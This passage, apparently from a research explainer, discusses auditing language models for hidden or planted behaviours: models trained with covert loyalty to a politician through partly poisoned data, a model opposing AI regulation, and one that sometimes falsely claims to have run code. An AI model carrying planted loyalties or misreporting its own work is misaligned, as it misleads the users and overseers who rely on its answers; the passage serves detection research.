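The investigator's guess doesn't have to match the hidden behavior exactly. To test a model that opposed AI regulation, Kane and colleagues used replies that dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment of advanced AI. But they didn't measure false positive or false negative rates.

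Limited-parameter fine-tuning can show that a model has a tendency, but not whether somebody planted it. The method worked on Qwen3.6, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code, and on Gemma 3, which can express distress in long conversations. As far as anyone knows, neither developer intended these behaviors.

These methods could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. If a trace in the activations pointed to a particular politician, the investigator could test that name in a swap or write examples of loyalty to that person for limited-parameter fine-tuning. Lamerton and Roger's models would be good ones to test this on. The hardest case would be the model for which only about 3% of the training data taught the loyalty, because the other conversations might leave no readable trace of the politician.
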